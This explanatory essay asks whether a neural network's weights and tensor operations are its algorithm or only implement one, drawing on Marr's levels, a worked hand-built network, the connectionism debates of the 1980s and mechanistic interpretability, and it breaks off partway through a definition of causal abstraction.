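# Are a Neural Network's Weights and Tensor Operations Its Algorithm, or Only the Implementation of One?

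## Two descriptions of one network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are networks of this kind. Anyone with a copy of such a model can write down every operation it performs and every number it uses. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, also write much shorter descriptions, which explain in a few steps that a person can follow how a model adds two numbers or keeps track of a name in a sentence. The question is which of these descriptions states the network's algorithm. The arithmetic may be the algorithm and the shorter description a summary of it, or the arithmetic may only implement the algorithm that the shorter description states, as transistors implement addition in a pocket calculator.

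The long description covers all of the network's behaviour. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, because its vectors, activation functions and weights account for everything it does. But they complain that these facts give people no grasp of the principles at work. Someone with all of a language model's weights on paper would still not know whether the model carries the one when it adds 47 and 85.

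### Weights, activations and the forward pass

Weights are numbers that are learned during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. Each activation is the value of one unit, or artificial neuron. The units form layers, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next.

A simple layer works in two steps. The first step is a matrix multiplication, which makes each new number a weighted sum of the old activations. If the old activations are 2 and 3 and the weights are 10 and −1, the new number is 2 × 10 + 3 × (−1) = 17. The matrix is a rectangular table of these weights, with one column for each new number. The second step is nonlinear. A common choice is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which replaces any negative number with 0 and leaves the others alone. Without a nonlinear step, extra layers would add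 nothing, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one multiplication by another matrix.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, combines these ingredients on a larger scale. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. Every layer then updates the vectors in two steps. In the attention step, the model compares each token's vector with those of the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into proportions, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. The other step processes each token separately, using a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear step, and another matrix multiplication. The layer adds the results to the vectors it received. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in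 the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A tensor description gives all the weights and describes the forward pass as operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. This description is exact, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

### Circuits, patching and ablation

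The shorter accounts are usually circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with an account of how they interact to perform one task. The account normally mentions features, such as "this token is a name" or "these two tokens match". Features are properties of the input or of an intermediate result that the network encodes in its activations.

To find out which parts of a network matter, researchers change an internal value during a forward pass and see what depends on it. In patching, they replace an activation with the value it takes on another input. In ablation, they remove it, often by setting it to zero. Researchers call a circuit faithful to the degree that it behaves like the whole network when run alone or under such interventions.

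### Algorithms and Marr's cash register

In ordinary usage, an algorithm is a finite list of definite steps for solving a problem. The University of Washington's *Algorithm*, a page of course notes, lists five properties from the computer scientist Donald Knuth: an algorithm ends after finitely many steps, each step is precisely defined, it has an input, it has an output, and its steps are simple enough for whoever or whatever executes them. A forward pass seems to meet all five. So does a recipe of the form "check whether the first two symbols match, then check the next two", provided that whoever follows it can check for a match. The ordinary notion therefore covers both descriptions of a network, and computer scientists have no agreed formal definition that would exclude one of them.

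People on different sides of the question take much of their vocabulary from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision. Marr (1982) held that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the machine does, which for the register is addition, and why. Addition has certain properties in any notation: the order and grouping of the numbers do not affect the sum, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that brings the sum back to zero. Marr explained the use of addition by the customs of shopping. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing. The bill should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer divides them into two piles and pays for each separately.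 Buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing overall. By Marr's account, these rules define addition, which is why a register adds the prices rather than multiplying them.

The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows to add them. A cash register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The choice of representation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of 10 are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals but powers of 2 are not, and the reverse is true in binary.

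The implementation level is the physical form an algorithm takes. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying as she goes, may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of a cash register. Marr also gave the example of a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that played tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method. He thought the three levels were only loosely connected, since a choice at one level leaves many options at the others.

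*The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) points out that Marr meant levels of analysis, which are different kinds of question about one mechanism, not a ranking of parts and wholes. An engine is larger than its pistons, but that does not make a description of the engine algorithmic and a description of the pistons physical. Similarly, a description of a circuit is not algorithmic just because the circuit contains many weights. On Bechtel and Shagrir's view, the algorithmic level adds the organization that makes the parts produce the result, and that organization could produce the same result with other parts.

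Two groups that follow Marr both treat a neural network's weights as the low level, but they classify circuit research differently. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put circuits and activation patching at the implementation level with weights and units, alongside the study of neural circuits in brains. They look for the algorithmic level mainly in behaviour, such as a model's systematic errors and its judgments of similarity. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues place the hypotheses of circuit research at Marr's algorithmic level.

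Marr's cash register example leaves open whether a network's tensor operations are its algorithm or its implementation. Marr's implementation level is physical, but matrix multiplication is a mathematical operation that chips of very different designs, or a person with a pencil, can carry out. That would be a reason to move the tensor description up to the algorithmic level. However, the register's engineers knew the carrying rule before they built the machine, whereas nobody wrote a rule for addition into a language model. Researchers have only the trained weights from which to work out whether the model uses such a rule.

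### A network small enough to describe twice

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) present a hand-built network small enough to describe completely. Its task is to determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two diamonds and two smiling faces do, since both pairs match. A diamond with a square and a smile with a frown also do, since both pairs are mismatched. A matching pair and a mismatched pair do not. The psychologist David Premack introduced a test of this kind in 1983, and researchers have since used it to look for abstract thought in infants and animals. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons have not.

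The network represents each object as a 0 or a 1. It has four inputs (x1 to x4), two hidden layers between input and output with four units each (h1 to h4 in the first, k1 to k4 in the second), and one output (y). Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies ReLU. In the three matrices below, the label before each row names the input or unit whose value that row multiplies.

```
W1    x1 |   1  -1   0   0
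      x2 |  -1   1   0   0
      x3 |   0   0   1  -1
      x4 |   0   0  -1   1

W2    h1 |   1  -1   1   0
      h2 |   1  -1   1   0
      h3 |  -1   1   0   1
      h4 |  -1   1   0   1

W3    k1 |   1
      k2 |   1
      k3 |  -0.99
      k4 |  -0.99
```

An output of 0 means "same relation", and anything above 0 means "different relations". These 36 weights and the ReLU rule complete the tensor description.

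Take the input (0,1,1,1), in which the first pair is mismatched and the second matches. The first column of W1 gives 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The second column gives 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1. The third and fourth columns both give 0, because the last two inputs cancel. The first hidden layer therefore holds (0,1,0,0). Multiplying this by W2 picks out the matrix's second row, (1,−1,1,0), and ReLU leaves (1,0,1,0). The last step is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−0.99) = 0.01. That is above 0, so the answer is "different relations", which is right. The same procedure gives these results for three inputs:

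| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Last sum before ReLU | Output y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1,1) | (0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | same relation |
| (0,1,0,1) | (0,1,0,1) | (0,0,1,1) | −1.98 | 0 | same relation |
| (0,1,1,1) | (0,1,0,0) | (1,0,1,0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | different relations |

The minus signs in W3 are essential, but at least one circulating copy of the paper has +0.99 in both places. With +0.99, every input with two mismatched pairs, such as (0,1,0,1), would produce 1.98 and the wrong answer. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give a formula for a larger version of the network that subtracts the corresponding terms, which confirms the negative sign.

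A little algebra makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Write p for the gap between the first two inputs and q for the gap between the last two, both taken as positive numbers. The first hidden layer computes p and q, each spread over two units, one for each direction the gap can run. The second computes the difference between p and q, again over two units, along with p and q themselves. The output is then

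y = ReLU( |p − q| − 0.99 (p + q) ).

The other description of the network involves no arithmetic. In it, the network checks whether the first two inputs are equal, whether the last two are equal, and then whether those two checks gave the same result. For (0,0,1,1), the first two checks give yes and yes, so the answer is "same relation". For (0,1,0,1), they give no and no, so the answer is again "same relation". For (0,1,1,1), they give no and yes, so the answer is "different relations".

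Geiger and colleagues also say where in the network each test takes place. The first test gives "yes" when the first two units of the first hidden layer have equal values, and the second gives "yes" when the other two do. The third gives "yes" when y is 0 or less. The four units of the second hidden layer correspond to nothing in the short description. Producing the short description therefore involves dropping some units, merging others into pairs, and merging ranges of numbers into yes or no.

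The three equality tests give the same answer as the network on all sixteen possible inputs of 0s and 1s. The gaps p and q can each be only 0 or 1. If both are 0, y is 0. If both are 1, the last sum is −1.98 and y is again 0. If only one of them is 1, y is 0.01.

Patching shows that the agreement extends to the inside of the network. If we run the network on (0,0,1,1) but set the last two units of the first hidden layer to (0,1), their values on the input (0,1,0,1), the output changes from 0 to 0.01. The three tests predict this change, because the first result is still "yes" but the second has become "no", so the two no longer agree. This kind of relation is called causal abstraction: interventions on a simple model have the same effects as the matching interventions on a network.

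Ablation is less precise even here. Setting the first two units of the first hidden layer to zero makes the network run as if the first pair always matched, rather than deleting the first test, because equal values in those units mean "yes". Setting only the second unit to zero makes the answer wrong for (0,1,1,1) but leaves it correct for (1,0,1,1), because that unit responds only when the second object's number is larger than the first's.

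Many sets of weights fit the same short description. Replacing −0.99 with −0.5 in the last matrix changes the third output in the table from 0.01 to 0.5 but leaves every answer the same. For inputs of 0 and 1, the subtraction is not even necessary, since |p − q| alone separates the cases. The subtraction becomes useful when two mismatched pairs can differ by unequal amounts, as in the larger version, where a pair of random numbers represents each shape.

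The short description is exact only for a limited range of inputs. The input (0,1,0,200) lies outside the range for which Geiger and colleagues set up the comparison. Both pairs are mismatched, so the equality tests give "same relation", but the network's output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "different relations". The tensor description gives the correct output even here. Networks that learn the task from examples are also less tidy than this one, because training tends to spread a single piece of information over many units. Still, the example shows that a short description can be exact for a stated set of inputs. Experiments are needed to find out how often circuits in large models come close to this standard.

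### Five answers

Some people hold that the weights and tensor operations are the algorithm, and that a circuit is an interpretation of it. Others think the tensor operations only implement an algorithm, which the right short description would state. One can also count both descriptions as algorithms, stated at different levels of detail. On another view, circuits are idealizations, known to be false in detail but useful for explaining and predicting. They could also be seen as what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns, regularities that can be described more briefly than by listing the data, even if the description contains errors. Some researchers think that for many tasks there may be no compact algorithm to find, because the model relies on many local rules, each covering some of the inputs, whose combined contributions determine the answer.

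## The view that the weights and tensor operations are the algorithm

The view that a network's weights and operations are its algorithm is older than the transformer. Psychologists were already arguing about it in 1985 with regard to connectionist models of human memory and language. Those models had the same basic components as today's networks but were far smaller.

### Broadbent against Rumelhart and McClelland

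The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed a distributed model of memory, in which each memory is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many memories. The psychologist Donald Broadbent accepted that the brain probably stores memories this way. But he thought distribution was a question of physiology, at Marr's implementation level, and that psychology should be about the computational level. If so, psychological experiments had no bearing on the distributed model.

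In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level. That level covers which problems are hard for a system, how long they take and how noise degrades its performance. Psychologists run experiments on these questions, and the distributed model was meant to answer them. Broadbent had also argued that a system with a separate place for each item could compute anything a distributed system can. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this kind of equivalence too weak to settle anything. Two sorting programs can return the same ordered list without one being an implementation of the other. The running time of one may grow exponentially with the length of the list, while that of the other grows only a little faster than the length.

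The main rival to the distributed model was John Morton's logogen model of 1969, in which each word has its own detector, called a logogen. Encountering a word once makes it easier to recognize again, but the benefit depends on whether the person heard or read the word, and even on its format. A logogen theorist therefore has to decide whether a word has one logogen or several. A distributed model doesn't require this choice, because patterns of activity can overlap to any degree, and the network can contain the equivalent of half a logogen. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that logogens were convenient approximations, and that the actual algorithms could be stated precisely only with a distributed model.

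Many of Rumelhart and McClelland's colleagues had a different objection, which people still raise about neural networks. They compared the logogen model of word recognition to a program written in a language such as Pascal, and the connectionist network to the assembly code that a compiler produces from that program, a long list of elementary instructions for the processor. Psychologists, they argued, might as well work in Pascal. Rumelhart and McClelland thought the analogy very misleading, because Pascal and assembly code are certain to correspond exactly only when the assembly code was compiled from Pascal. Compilers produce only a small fraction of all possible assembly programs, and a program written directly in assembly code may have no exact counterpart in Pascal.

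The point also applies to language models, because nothing in their training guarantees that an exact shorter description exists. The hand-built network for comparing pairs has one, but its makers chose the weights with the task in mind. A language model might still have an exact short description, just as a program written in assembly code might happen to match a Pascal program.

### Smolensky's subconceptual level

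Rumelhart and McClelland replaced the compiler comparison with one from physics. Newtonian mechanics treats a ball as a single object and predicts its path very well, but it only approximates quantum theory, and physicists know where the approximation fails. The comparison came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who later developed it into a general position.

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) distinguishes two levels of describing a connectionist network. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, such as "verb" and "past tense". The subconceptual level consists of the activations of individual units and the weights between them, and Smolensky compares the weights to the program in a conventional computer. His central hypothesis is that skills people exercise without consciously following rules, such as fluent speech,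 can generally be described completely, formally and precisely only at the subconceptual level. He expects conceptual descriptions of such skills to be incomplete, qualitative or approximate.

He illustrated this with the way children learn the past tense. A young child who reliably says "went" may later start to say "goed" or "wented". If the child had stored a rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", there would be no obvious reason to lose it. The error is easier to explain in the network that Rumelhart and McClelland built to model it, because the same weights serve every verb. Weights that produce "went" in a small vocabulary of mostly irregular verbs fail once training on many regular verbs shifts the output towards "-ed". Further training adjusts the weights to cancel the "-ed" for "go". A list of rules could describe the network's answers at any one stage, but the changes from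 stage to stage come from the weights.

Smolensky accepted that networks can follow rules. A rule-based description would closely fit a network that had memorized verbal instructions and carried them out one at a time. But he rejected the claim that connectionist networks merely implement symbolic programs that account for behaviour exactly and completely. He wrote that if this claim were true, his own hypothesis would be false.

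Smolensky also addressed the objection that there is no reason to stop at the weights, since a computer running a network consists of transistors, and the transistors consist of particles. He replied that anyone who wants to predict behaviour can ignore every level below the highest one that permits an exact description. By this standard, a transformer's chips are irrelevant because the tensor description already yields the output. Higher-level descriptions in terms of circuits cannot replace it as long as they are only approximate.

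The same standard can count against the view. For inputs of 0 and 1, the three equality tests are the highest-level exact description of the hand-built network, and one can ignore the matrices. Smolensky's argument therefore favours the tensor description only where no exact higher-level description exists. He offered that as a hypothesis, and said he was formulating the connectionist position rather than arguing for its scientific merit.

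### Pylyshyn's functional architecture

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed another way to decide what belongs to an algorithm. He held that every computing system has a functional architecture, a fixed set of basic operations, and that an algorithm is a procedure stated in those operations. *Implementing Architectures*, part of a cognitive science textbook on LibreTexts, explains that the components of the architecture explain algorithms, and that only the architecture is described in physical terms. In a passage on the University of Southampton discussion page *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, Pylyshyn stresses the difference between executing an algorithm directly and first emulating another architecture, then executing the algorithm on that. For example, a laptop that emulates an old games console runs the console's instructions by executing its own.

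Pylyshyn tested whether an operation is basic in people by asking whether beliefs and goals can alter it. The Southampton page gives the example of the moon, which looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky. People who know its size has not changed still see it as larger, which suggests that the process behind the illusion is part of the architecture.

In a transformer, the obvious candidates for basic operations are matrix multiplication, the nonlinear function, and the comparing and mixing of vectors in attention. No prompt can make the model skip a layer or use a different nonlinear function. Checking whether two tokens match is not one of these operations, so a model that does this has to build the check from multiplications and additions. On this reading, the tensor description, unlike a circuit-level one, is stated in the system's own basic operations.

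The criterion gives this result only after one has decided what the system is. Many chips carry out a large matrix multiplication as a long series of smaller operations, so someone who starts from the chip can call matrix multiplication a routine and look for the basic operations further down. The algorithm could also lie above the weights. Prompts cannot change the weights, so Pylyshyn's test would seem to place them in the architecture. The whole trained model would then be the machine, and its algorithm would be whatever procedure it follows on a given prompt, such as a set of instructions for adding two numbers. Smolensky avoids this by treating the weights as the program, but that is a separate assumption. In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) similarly concludes that where to draw the line between Marr's levels in a language model is usually a choice that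 needs an argument. Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor used considerations of this kind against the connectionists.

### Completeness, interventions and hardware

Another argument for the view is that the tensor description leaves nothing out. It covers every input, including those on which the shorter description fails, such as (0,1,0,200) in the hand-built network.

We can also use the tensor description to predict the effect of any intervention on the network's activations. Suppose the hand-built network is given the input (0,0,1,1), so all its hidden units are 0 and its output means "same relation". If we set the first unit of the second hidden layer, k1, to 0.5, the last matrix multiplies that value by 1 and the output becomes 0.5, which means "different relations". We cannot predict this from the equality tests, because nothing in them corresponds to k1.

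This success is guaranteed, however, because researchers define an intervention as a change to one of the numbers in the tensor description. Completeness by itself also doesn't show that the tensor description is the algorithm, since a full account of a computer's transistors would predict the same outputs. Someone who relies on completeness still needs a reason, such as Smolensky's, for choosing the tensor level over the ones below it.

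Another reason for this view is that the same weights can run on many kinds of chip. This is a good reason to deny that matrix multiplication is implementation in Marr's physical sense, but it does not show that no further algorithm exists above the matrices. Assembly code is not physical either, and Rumelhart and McClelland placed it, along with Pascal, well above the hardware.

### How exact is the tensor description?

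Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This rounding means that the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives the same result, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they round in the same way, and one forward pass of a large model contains billions of additions.

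Users can sometimes see these differences. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, but operators can set a parameter called temperature to 0 so that the model always takes the most probable token. In principle, the same prompt should then always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines, points out that in practice the same prompt can still produce different text, both on commercial services and with open-source software on a user's own machine.

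The main cause is that servers process requests from several users together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and software may group the additions differently for batches of different sizes. A rounding difference can then reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores, and after one changed token the rest of the text may differ. Servers that use other kinds of processor have the same problem. The usual explanation was that a chip's processing cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time. As the programmer Simon Willison relates (Willison, 2025), the post rejects this as the main cause because a typical forward pass contains no addition that depends on which core finishes first.

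Defenders of the view can respond in two ways. They can make the tensor description exact again by adding the number format and the order of every addition. But then the network's algorithm differs between chips, and may even change when another user sends a request to the same server, so defenders give up much of the argument from hardware. Alternatively, they can state the algorithm in ordinary arithmetic and accept that real machines carry it out with small errors. People normally talk about programs this way. Two computers that average the same list of numbers are said to run the same algorithm even if the last digits of their results differ.

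The more natural choice is to accept the rounding errors, but then critics of circuits can no longer object merely that circuits are inexact. They have to say how large an error is too large and why. They can answer that rounding errors are usually tiny, and that anyone who knows the number format and the order of the additions can calculate them, whereas researchers have to measure the gap between a circuit and its network and often cannot explain it.

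### The charge of triviality

Another objection is that the view is true but uninformative. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place matrix multiplication with the model's weights at the implementation level, along with the hardware that performs it. They observe that every output of every network has what they call a straightforward explanation, which is a trace of every step by which the network f computes the output y from the input x. This trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y. In the hand-built network, the calculation that leads from (0,1,1,1) to 0.01 is such a trace. It proves that the network gives 0.01 for that input, but it does not mention pairs or sameness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such traces poor explanations in most cases because they are neither concise nor illuminating.

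But a trace records one run, whereas an algorithm is a procedure for all inputs. The trace for (0,1,1,1) is like one worked sum, and the tensor description is like the method of adding by columns. The tensor description therefore does not automatically share the weakness of traces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a measure of faithfulness that compares the intermediate activations an explanation predicts with those in the network, layer by layer. The tensor description would get a perfect score. Its length and lack of recognizable features make it a poor explanation, but concluding that it is not an algorithm requires a further step.

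In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue that without some interpretation of a network, Marr's levels can be applied to it only trivially: one can call the activation vectors its representations and the forward pass its algorithm, but the analysis can go no further. This is a problem when explaining particular tasks, because the explanation of how a language model adds two numbers would be the same as the explanation of how it keeps track of a name, namely the forward pass with the same weights.

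The natural reply is that a procedure can be an algorithm even if nobody understands it. If a company loses the source code of its payroll program, the compiled instructions still work out everyone's wages by definite steps. Those instructions are still an algorithm, even if the company's programmers cannot follow them. None of Knuth's five properties requires an algorithm to be short or to make clear why it works. Smolensky acknowledged the difficulty of working at this level. He compared questions about networks to asking a physicist for the paths of 20 particles in a gas of 10,000, all with different masses and with 500,000 different forces between them. The physicist would offer some averages and, if those were not enough, would send the questioner to a computer.

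This reply is effective against the claim that the tensor description is not an algorithm at all. It is weaker against the objection that the description does not serve the purpose of Marr's algorithmic level, which is to help people understand the machine. A list of billions of numbers does not help much with that. Someone who holds the view can still answer that, for the reason Rumelhart and McClelland gave, a short and exact account may not exist even if people want one.

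### Can a language model read the weights?

A reader with more patience than a person might learn more from the list. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, November 2026) tested this with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained small image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave Claude, as text, the formula for every layer and the value of every weight, rounded to three decimal places. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks, and the prompts did not name the images or the classes. Networks that Ahmed rebuilt from the text came within 0.33 percentage points of the originals' accuracy, so the description was nearly complete.

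Claude was good at local arithmetic. It worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three steps, using a stored statistic that starts at 1 and by default keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step. A value near 0.729, or 0.9 cubed, therefore points to three steps. Claude also correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and noticed that the last layer separated four of the outputs (the vehicles) from the other six (the animals).

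Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs without otherwise changing the computation. Claude still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it named the classes as if they were in the usual CIFAR-10 order and misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For instance, it identified automobile and truck as deer and horse. Another network classified satellite images of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude said with 70% confidence that this network had learned from photographs of animals, and it labeled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed concluded that Claude was combining local calculations with its memory of famous datasets, and found no sign that it had traced the computation from input to output.

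The study covers only one model, mostly with a single run per condition, and Ahmed never asked Claude to calculate a forward pass. Perhaps no reader could follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. Ahmed also describes other work that had more success. In a report by Takehi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the game that a small network had learned to play, although the prompt explained what each input stood for. Language models that researchers trained to read weights, and which could hand part of the calculation to ordinary code, simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. But simulating a network reproduces what it does, which anyone with the weights and a computer can already do.

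## The view that tensor operations only implement the algorithm

Three years after Rumelhart and McClelland replied to Broadbent, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended a stronger version of his position in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. On their view, a connectionist network could think only by implementing a symbol-processing machine, and its units and weights would play the same role as the transistors in a computer.

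### Networks as hardware for symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn called a machine Classical if its symbols have parts and its operations respond to those parts. Their example is a machine that writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there. Because the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", one rule covers every inference of this form, including the one from "C and D" to "C". In the connectionist machine they compare it with, a unit labeled "A and B" activates a unit labeled "A". Only the labels have this part-whole relation, and the machine would run the same way with different labels. It needs a separate connection to infer "C" from "C and D".

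Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that human thought must be Classical because people who have one mental ability also have related ones. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, as one would expect if people build both thoughts from the same parts. A network could have this property too, provided that its units together formed a Classical machine. Rumelhart and McClelland agreed that such a network was possible. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected only to calling it a new theory of thinking.

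To tell whether a claim concerns the algorithm or its implementation, Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested asking whether it is also true of the hardware of a VAX, a common computer at the time. Connectionists emphasized that brains do many things at once. So does a VAX, because electrical activity runs through almost the entire machine, even though most of its programs take one step at a time. By the same test, we learn little about how a transformer adds 47 and 85 from knowing that it multiplies thousands of numbers in parallel.

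Like Rumelhart and McClelland, they accepted that differences in speed between inputs are evidence about the algorithm. This is awkward for language models, because a standard transformer performs the same operations on any two prompts of equal length. It takes as long over 20 + 30 as over 47 + 85, although a person has to carry in the second sum. The tensor description predicts this equal timing, and a carrying rule does not. But equal timing doesn't rule out carrying, since the adding circuit in a computer chip carries and still normally takes the same time for every sum.

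Fodor and Pylyshyn counted a description as cognitive if it treats the system's states as representing things in the world. A bare tensor description fails this test because it gives the activations' values but not their meanings. An account of a circuit that mentions names or matching tokens passes. But most connectionist models of the 1980s also passed, because their designers had assigned meanings to the units. Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledged this and concluded that those models were unsuccessful theories of thinking rather than theories of implementation. If individual activations in a language model represent something, as Smolensky expected of his subconceptual units, the weights that connect them may be part of the algorithm.

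Their argument starts from human thought, so it cannot show that any particular network implements a symbolic algorithm. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also objected that structure could not be the main point of disagreement, because connectionists had often tried to represent it in networks. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes between implementing some symbolic system and implementing a particular one researchers have in mind. A language model could do the first without the second if, for example, it added numbers by a definite algorithm that no school teaches.

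### Weights as a compiled program

Interpretability researchers usually make the case with a comparison to software. Someone who has only a program's binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from readable source code, must reverse engineer it, which means working backwards to find out what the program does and how. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a note from June 2022, matches the two cases part by part:

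| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and operations |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron, or a direction in activation space that encodes a feature |

A statement such as y = x + 5 is useless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Binaries usually lack variable names, so a reverse engineer has to work out which parts of memory belong together and what each part represents. Similarly, a weight specifies how strongly one activation affects another, and nobody can interpret it without knowing what both activations mean. Olah concludes that finding interpretable features is arguably the central task of the field.

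The comparison also suggests how to understand a system with too many possible inputs to test. Programmers can understand ordinary software because its code is much shorter than a list of every input and its output. A network's weights are also a finite description, even when there are hundreds of billions of them. Olah doesn't expect the explanations to be short, and he thinks reverse engineering a network will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

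Other researchers define their work in similar terms. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes mechanistic interpretability as going from learned weights to human-interpretable algorithms, like going from a binary back to source code. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, defines it as translating a network's inner computations into "human-understandable algorithms". Ku and colleagues describe a model's solutions as realized in weights and units, although they put circuits at the implementation level too. *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) prioritizes the algorithmic level over physical realization, but its definition of an algorithm, like Knuth's, also covers a forward pass.

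These definitions describe what researchers hope to find. The term "human-understandable" narrows which algorithms they are looking for without restricting which procedures count as algorithms. Olah calls a network's parameters "in some sense a binary computer program", which supports the modest claim that the weights are a program in an unreadable form. Rumelhart and McClelland's objection to the compiler analogy also applies to his comparison, since nobody compiled a language model's weights from source code.

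### One interpreter, many programs

A stronger argument against the tensor description is that models with very different abilities can share all their operations. Two transformers of the same design, one trained to translate and the other to play chess, can run on identical code, with the same matrix multiplications, nonlinear steps and attention steps in the same order. Since the models use different methods, the procedure they share cannot be either model's method. Similarly, a programming language interpreter runs a payroll program and a chess program by the same cycle of reading and carrying out instructions, but we would not call that cycle the payroll algorithm.

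But the tensor description includes the weights, which differ between the two transformers. Alan Turing showed that a universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine if given a description of it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn note that this description uniquely determines the simulated machine's behaviour. The universal machine identifies the computation only together with the description. Similarly, in Olah's table the weights correspond to the program and only the architecture corresponds to the interpreter. The argument from the two transformers therefore refutes the idea that the architecture is the algorithm, which Smolensky never held. The tensor description identifies the program, even if it is hard to read.

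A revised version of the argument is that the tensor description treats some networks as different algorithms when they implement the same one. In a ReLU network, we can double every weight leading into a hidden unit, including its bias, and halve every weight leading out of it. The unit's activation doubles, but its effect on the next layer stays the same, so the network's output is identical for every input. The two networks have different tensor descriptions, but few people would say that they use different algorithms. Defenders of the tensor description can answer that this change is as trivial as renaming a variable, which changes a program's text but not its algorithm, and that they ignore such changes.

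That answer covers only simple cases. Two models trained from different random starting weights can end up with weights that no rescaling or reordering makes equal. Researchers may still want to say that both models carry the one when they add. To do so, they need a description of carrying that doesn't refer to particular weights, and a standard for deciding when a network fits it.

### When one causal model implements another

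The most precise standard comes from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger et al.), which treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. Running the model means computing all the values in order, starting with the inputs.

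The three equality tests from the hand-built network form a causal model with seven variables. A1 to A4 are the inputs. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 is the result of the same test on A3 and A4, and C is the result of the same test on B1 and B2. On the input (0,0,0,1), B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0.

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces a mechanism with a fixed value. If we hold B2 at 1 and run the model on (0,0,0,1) again, C becomes 1, even though the second pair doesn't match. Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that substitute a different function, such as one that sets B2 to 1 only when both of its inputs are 1.

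A neural network is a causal model too. Each activation is a variable, and its mechanism is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

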